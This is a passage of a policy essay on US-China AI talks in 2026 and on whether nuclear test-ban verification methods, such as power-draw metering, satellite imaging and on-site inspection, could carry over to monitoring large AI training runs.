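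After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives November as the date of the next round, and so does the American statement, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Lonergan stresses that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings.

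In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warnings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

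Xinhua's Russian service reported on 28 September that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, had welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. At the same briefing, according to Sputnik's Chinese service, a journalist suggested that the new mechanism reflected the narrower American approach of safety talks and alerts. China had recently founded its own international organisation for AI cooperation. China may therefore accept a bilateral channel for emergencies but resist a monitoring system that only the two governments control.

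Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and that Trump asked for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump also said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

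Bessent said the leaders' agreement to involve humans in military decisions was one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent defended the controls and called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

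The status of the talks remained unclear after the Shenzhen meeting. Five days later, a photo caption above an essay by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due in November. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place or that the incident channel was working.

### What an incident notice would say

The two governments have not publicly defined which incidents would require a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

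Chinese commentators have been at least as specific as American officials. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"), by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests starting with a shared scale of risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control over a model. The governments would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one of them failed to report. The piece cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that there had been too little time in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November.

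*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, outlines how this work could be organised. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The two sides would review incidents together afterwards. Existing defence channels would handle military AI.

Such a channel would be useful even without a treaty. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises a warning by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, a prompt explanation might prevent retaliation. Yuyuan Tantian makes the more scientific argument that without reports, nobody can build up a record of cases and learn how the risks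 develop. Seismologists used their catalogues of ordinary earthquakes in a similar way.

A seismometer in Kazakhstan records an explosion in China whether or not China reports it, but an AI incident that stays inside one company's computers may leave no trace abroad. The other government therefore cannot tell whether it is receiving every report. Only incidents that spread across borders would provide a check. If a country detected an intrusion by a foreign AI system and had received no warning, the other government might have withheld the report or not known what its own companies were doing.

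Improving this knowledge may require domestic changes. Asia Society finds that, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The White House removed the center's new director after four days in April 2026, and officials reportedly told the center in June to pause publishing its evaluations. China also lacks a body with clear authority to judge the risks of advanced models. Each government could therefore send a senior official who lacks technical support, or an expert who has no authority to make commitments.

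Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks might be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither the United States nor China wants AI to spread dangerous knowledge in these fields to others. Since April 2024, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. The agency could hardly open those tests to Chinese officials, but the two countries could compare how they organise tests and how they decide when a result is alarming.

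Experts in both countries want the talks to stay modest. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods if the arrangement is reciprocal, but says China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Sheehan proposes that each country improve safety for its own reasons and use the dialogue to learn what the other is doing. American officials could not take a Chinese promise on trust, but he thinks they could often tell from detailed conversations whether their counterparts understood a risk and had worked on it.

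Sheehan would walk away if China treated safety as a concession to trade for looser chip controls. That linkage may be hard to avoid while Bessent leads on both trade and AI. Trump and Xi next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have tariffs to settle.

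## Where the nuclear experience carries over to AI and where it does not

Proposals for monitoring AI borrow from two nuclear traditions with different purposes. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon distinguish IAEA inspections, which check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, from arms-control verification, in which states check each other. They both come from nuclear policy, and they think AI researchers often confuse the two. Test-ban monitoring is unusual within arms control because nearly all of it is done from outside the country being monitored. Monitoring AI training would probably require equipment inside the building where the training happens, so inspections of reactors and missile factories are closer precedents than the seismic network.

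### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections close enough to catch cheating may also reveal how to defeat the inspected country. In their model, monitoring has to detect cheating often enough to deter it, but reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

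If we ignore a small discount for later gains, a state has no reason to cheat secretly when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance and withdraw in response to cheating. G is the gain from having the weapon rather than being punished, and k is the cost of the effort.

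Suppose S is 5, G is 30 and k is 0.5. If the effort has a 10% chance of success per period, monitors need to detect it at least 44% of the time. If the chance is 15%, the required detection rate rises to 76%. Suppose also that any inspections good enough to detect more than 60% of cheating would expose the inspected country to attack. A deal is then possible for the slower weapon, with its 10% chance of success per period, but not for the faster one at 15%.

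Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes, but that office also guarded him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

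A state may also want to hide its weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed what the minister in charge of the navy called "the bareness of the cupboard". A complete register of AI chips would show Washington how far behind China was and how well American export controls were working. China might want to keep that secret even if it did not intend to cheat.

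Daley argues that in AI, progress on one verification problem can make another worse. More access gives inspectors more assurance but exposes more secrets, while restricting it leaves doubt that domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis does not resolve this, because it helps inspectors find both violations and secrets in the same data. For example, a sensor that a monitor installs beside a chip to recognise training might also reveal what the operator is training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites earlier work in which observers recovered details of a model's design from a chip's magnetic field.

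The 1987 missile treaty is the most encouraging precedent, because better engineering made a useful level of inspection safe enough to accept. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not safely accept them itself. Negotiators later settled for continuous access to one factory on each side, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that the sensor measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

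Confidential computing could do something similar for AI, but governments cannot rely on it yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites earlier work which found that the versions on AI chips did not yet cover jobs that run on several chips, as all large training runs do. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would cover them.

Baker argues that, with good privacy-preserving methods, the remaining fears would be no worse than the ones states accepted in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear power facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. This is a fair reply to worries about revealing where data centres are. It is less convincing as a reply to worries about revealing what they run, because a missile sensor had to check one narrow fact about one object, whereas a data centre may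 run thousands of different jobs for customers with secrets to protect. A neutral data centre would reduce the exposure, but Coe and Vaynman warn that a third party helps only if both sides believe it is impartial and free of the other's spies.

### Looking for a seismic wave

The station in Kazakhstan recorded the small event near Lop Nur without needing China's consent. Nobody has found a signal of AI training that travels across borders the way seismic waves do.

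| Signal | Where monitors can record it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic wave | In other countries, often thousands of kilometres away | Time, place and size of an explosion | Small or muffled explosions |
| Radioactive xenon | In other countries, if gas escapes and the wind is right | That an explosion was nuclear | Leaks are unreliable and medical plants release similar gas |
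| Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | From orbit | Where a large data centre is and whether it is running | Does not show what the chips are doing |
| Electricity entering a site | At the site or through its supplier | Total energy use, perhaps the rhythm of training | Needs cooperation and leaves room for hidden work |
| Current drawn by a chip | Inside the server | Work that differs from a recording of permitted work | Needs close access and an honest recording |

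In their survey, Scher and Thiergart thought satellite methods could be ready in under a year. Infrared images might reveal a working data centre because constant use and cooling keep it at a fairly steady temperature all day. Satellites are also more useful while a site is being built than after its owner has hidden it, as *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes for undersea data centres.

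The closest equivalent to a seismic wave may be the rhythm of a training run. Thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their combined power use rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes detecting this rhythm with a meter at the point where electricity enters a rack or a whole site. The meter would take about ten readings a second, compared with the 200,000 a second that Kimpson recorded from one chip, so it should expose much less about the model. The measurement also has an ordinary use, because grid operators already have to manage these swings. But the paper tested its method on simulated data, and the meter would still need a willing host or electricity supplier.

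Total energy use is a poor measure of how much computing took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format and where the chip stores the data. The operator controls both, so the same amount of electricity can power very different numbers of operations. Using measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a power meter alone might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. They also found that an operator could hide at least 41% while matching the expected energy use.

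With the most cooperation they considered, including the ability to rerun declared work, the bound fell to 5.9%. If these fractions applied to the earlier example of a site with 30,000 H100 chips, an operator hiding 41% of peak capacity could complete a secret run of 10^26 operations in about 94 days. At 5.9%, the same run would take about 650 days. Cooperation thus makes a nearly useless limit useful, but an operator with almost two years could still complete a secret run.

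The closest nuclear precedent is the inspection of civilian nuclear plants. A senior American official said in 1967 that intelligence could often locate such plants, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". The same is true of data centres. Civilian satellite analysis and electricity records can help inspectors choose where to go, but they cannot replace a visit the way a good seismic network often can.

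Fujimoto and Benz add that no instrument can yet show in advance whether an AI system will do harm, at least to a standard that experts in different countries would accept. An agreement can avoid this difficulty by limiting computation, which is physical, instead of danger. But it would then restrict some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that need little computation.

### Permitted and forbidden work on the same chips

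Seismologists can usually tell an earthquake from an explosion by the seismic waves. But the same chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. People monitoring the chips might measure the computation perfectly and still not know its purpose.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies and found that arms control was hardest when a technology was widespread and outsiders could not tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Cyber weapons and modern space technology fall into this "dead zone", and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to as well. Plants for making nuclear fuel are also hard to tell from weapons plants, but they have few other uses, so states could let inspectors in without revealing much about the rest of their economy or armed forces. AI lacks this advantage because it has many uses in both.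 A July 2026 paper from NIPP, a hawkish American defence institute, likewise calls it a "category error" to treat a general-purpose technology like a weapon that inspectors can count and cap.

These arguments are strong against a ban on military AI, which is what Vaynman and Volpe mainly had in mind. They are weaker against a rule that covers every large training run, whatever its purpose, because monitors would not need to separate military from civilian work. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option from the period between the world wars. A ban on all mechanised vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but the civilian economy would have lost too much. A strict cap on AI training would cause similar losses. A duty to declare large runs, as in Daley's example, would cause much smaller losses because the runs could continue.

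Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could instead regulate behaviour, such as attacks on foreign networks, and respond to its effects. This avoids most of the inspection problem, but a government can act only after the damage is done. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September fits this approach.

Monitors could also learn what normal activity looks like from ordinary AI work, much as seismologists learned from earthquake catalogues. Unlike earthquakes, though, the examples of normal AI work may come from an operator who wants to hide something in them. In Kimpson's experiment, even a small share of hidden training in the reference recordings could leave the detector unable to spot such training.

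This is a good argument for starting joint work early. Before a limit exists, an operator has less reason to corrupt the recordings, and each side can inspect how the other makes them. But a government that expects a treaty might start cheating in advance, and new chips and software would require new recordings.

### What could take less than 38 years

The experts in Geneva designed their network in 1958, and governments signed a comprehensive test ban 38 years later, in 1996. If preparations for an AI agreement began in 2026 and took as long, they would finish in 2064. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, which would mean 19 to 76 cycles over those 38 years. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, still uses inspection procedures from 1997 because chemical weapons have changed little.

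Even a fairly quick negotiation would face this problem. Talks on the test ban lasted about 32 months. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has recently doubled every seven months, and at that rate it would grow about 24-fold in 32 months. Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit. If the computing needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2026 would need only 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. Baker therefore suggests a threshold that authorities can update.

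Private companies make many of the decisions that set the pace of AI development. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that leading laboratories can now change global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations.

But 38 years overstates how long the technical work took. The test-ban talks stopped for long periods, and Richards and Zavales think seismology was good enough by the late 1960s, about ten years after the first fully contained underground test. The first xenon detector joined the network 14 years after the treaty opened for signature. Even ten to fourteen years is far too slow for AI, so the question is which steps could go faster.

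| Step | Test-ban monitoring | Scope for going faster with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outline design | Seven weeks in 1958 | Little, since several designs already exist |
| Instruments | About six years for the American-built earthquake network, 14 for the first certified xenon detector | Large for satellites and meters, smaller for chips that resist tampering |
| Examples of violations | One contained underground explosion by mid-1958 | Very large, since engineers can start a test run at any time |
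| Worldwide trials | Three, beginning in 1984, 1991 and 1995 | Moderate, if companies lend working sites |
| Negotiation | About 32 months | Depends on the governments |
| Entry into force | Still incomplete after 30 years | Large, if two governments can act without waiting for others to ratify |

AI researchers can produce test cases much more easily than nuclear researchers could. Kimpson recorded 188 usable episodes of hidden training in a single day, while the Geneva experts had to rely on one contained nuclear explosion. Engineers can therefore measure an AI detector's errors much faster, at least on a small system. Finding out whether a determined state can defeat the detector will take longer, because skilled attackers need time with the equipment and engineers have to repair what the attackers break.

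Some monitoring work needs no agreement. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 IAEA tools and asked which could have an AI version. She thinks independent researchers could soon build a public database of model releases, chip shipments and company announcements. The IAEA's own database of public information collects new items twice a day, and its analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day maintaining it. A complete inventory of the hardware in each data centre would be much harder, because an authority would have to compel companies to report it.

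Governments could also sign an agreement before the monitoring is ready. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) finds that nearly 40% of arms-control agreements have no oversight, but considers such agreements fragile. Signing early would suit an exchange of incident reports better than a limit on training, where one undetected violation might matter a great deal.

Panda thinks politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, but still advises technical experts to prepare when an agreement looks unlikely. A recent book by Vaynman supports this advice. She argues that changes of leadership or social unrest can make governments uncertain about a rival and open the way to agreements, some with light monitoring and some with intensive inspections.

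### A civilian system that looks like espionage

The founders of a shared civilian monitoring system have to decide whether to tell the states they invite that it could later help verify a treaty. A rival that is told this may refuse to join for fear of espionage. Hiding the purpose may attract more members at first, but the founders may lose those members' trust when they learn of it.

The American earthquake network of the 1960s is only a partial test of how a hidden military role affects a civilian project, because anyone who followed the science could discover its military funding. The UN inspections in Iraq are a clearer warning. The inspectors' official task was disarmament, but American intelligence also used their access, which gave Saddam good reason to fear further visits. A civilian AI project with a hidden intelligence role could give governments the same reason to fear later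 inspections, even those with no such role.

Being open about a verification purpose does not always drive states away. Norway and Gorbachev's Soviet Union both admitted instruments meant for test-ban verification, although neither was a reluctant rival. West Germany's experience may be more relevant. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also recognised that inspections would benefit West Germany by showing Moscow that the country was not secretly building a bomb, which gave the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

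On balance, the founders of a shared monitoring system should say from the beginning that it may be used to verify a treaty. They should set written limits on who can use the data, and give each government the same data and an equal role in the design. Some states may then refuse to join, but a state that would leave on learning the purpose is not a reliable host for a verification system.

Shared equipment also creates a risk of intrusion. A device inside a data centre sits close to valuable models, and either government might suspect the other of building a hidden function into it. Sensors that are physically separate from the chips are safer because they do not need to send them commands. Both governments could inspect the designs and take apart devices they choose at random. But a sensor that cannot sabotage a computer may still collect confidential information from it, so limits on what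 it records would still be needed.

### A state that expects to win

A government that expects AI to give it a lasting, decisive advantage may not want monitoring at all. Daley acknowledges that advance warning of large training runs would mainly help the state that was behind, so a state confident of its lead would have little reason to provide it. NIPP thinks China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. But a state that is behind does not always favour limits. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider nuclear arms control until it has caught up with the United States.

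Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Coe and Vaynman's model gives some support to the idea that even the leading country could gain from a deal. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, two rational states could always find a bargain, however tempting it was to cheat, because both would save the cost of a race. The terms could be unequal. For example, the leader could insist on a higher computing limit for itself and still spend less than it would in a race.

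The model assumes, however, that one short period of secret work is unlikely to succeed, so the other side has time to respond. That assumption was reasonable for battleships, which took years to build. It may not hold for AI if a data centre that can finish a run of 10^26 operations in under three days could produce a decisive advantage in that time. Better monitoring would then help only if it detected preparations, such as the construction of the data centre.

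Daley's case for reciprocal warning is strongest when neither government can be sure that a lead will last. Even a government that expects to win might join a civilian system for its ordinary benefits, since joining would not commit it to any limit. It would probably offer older or smaller sites and keep the system away from its most advanced ones.
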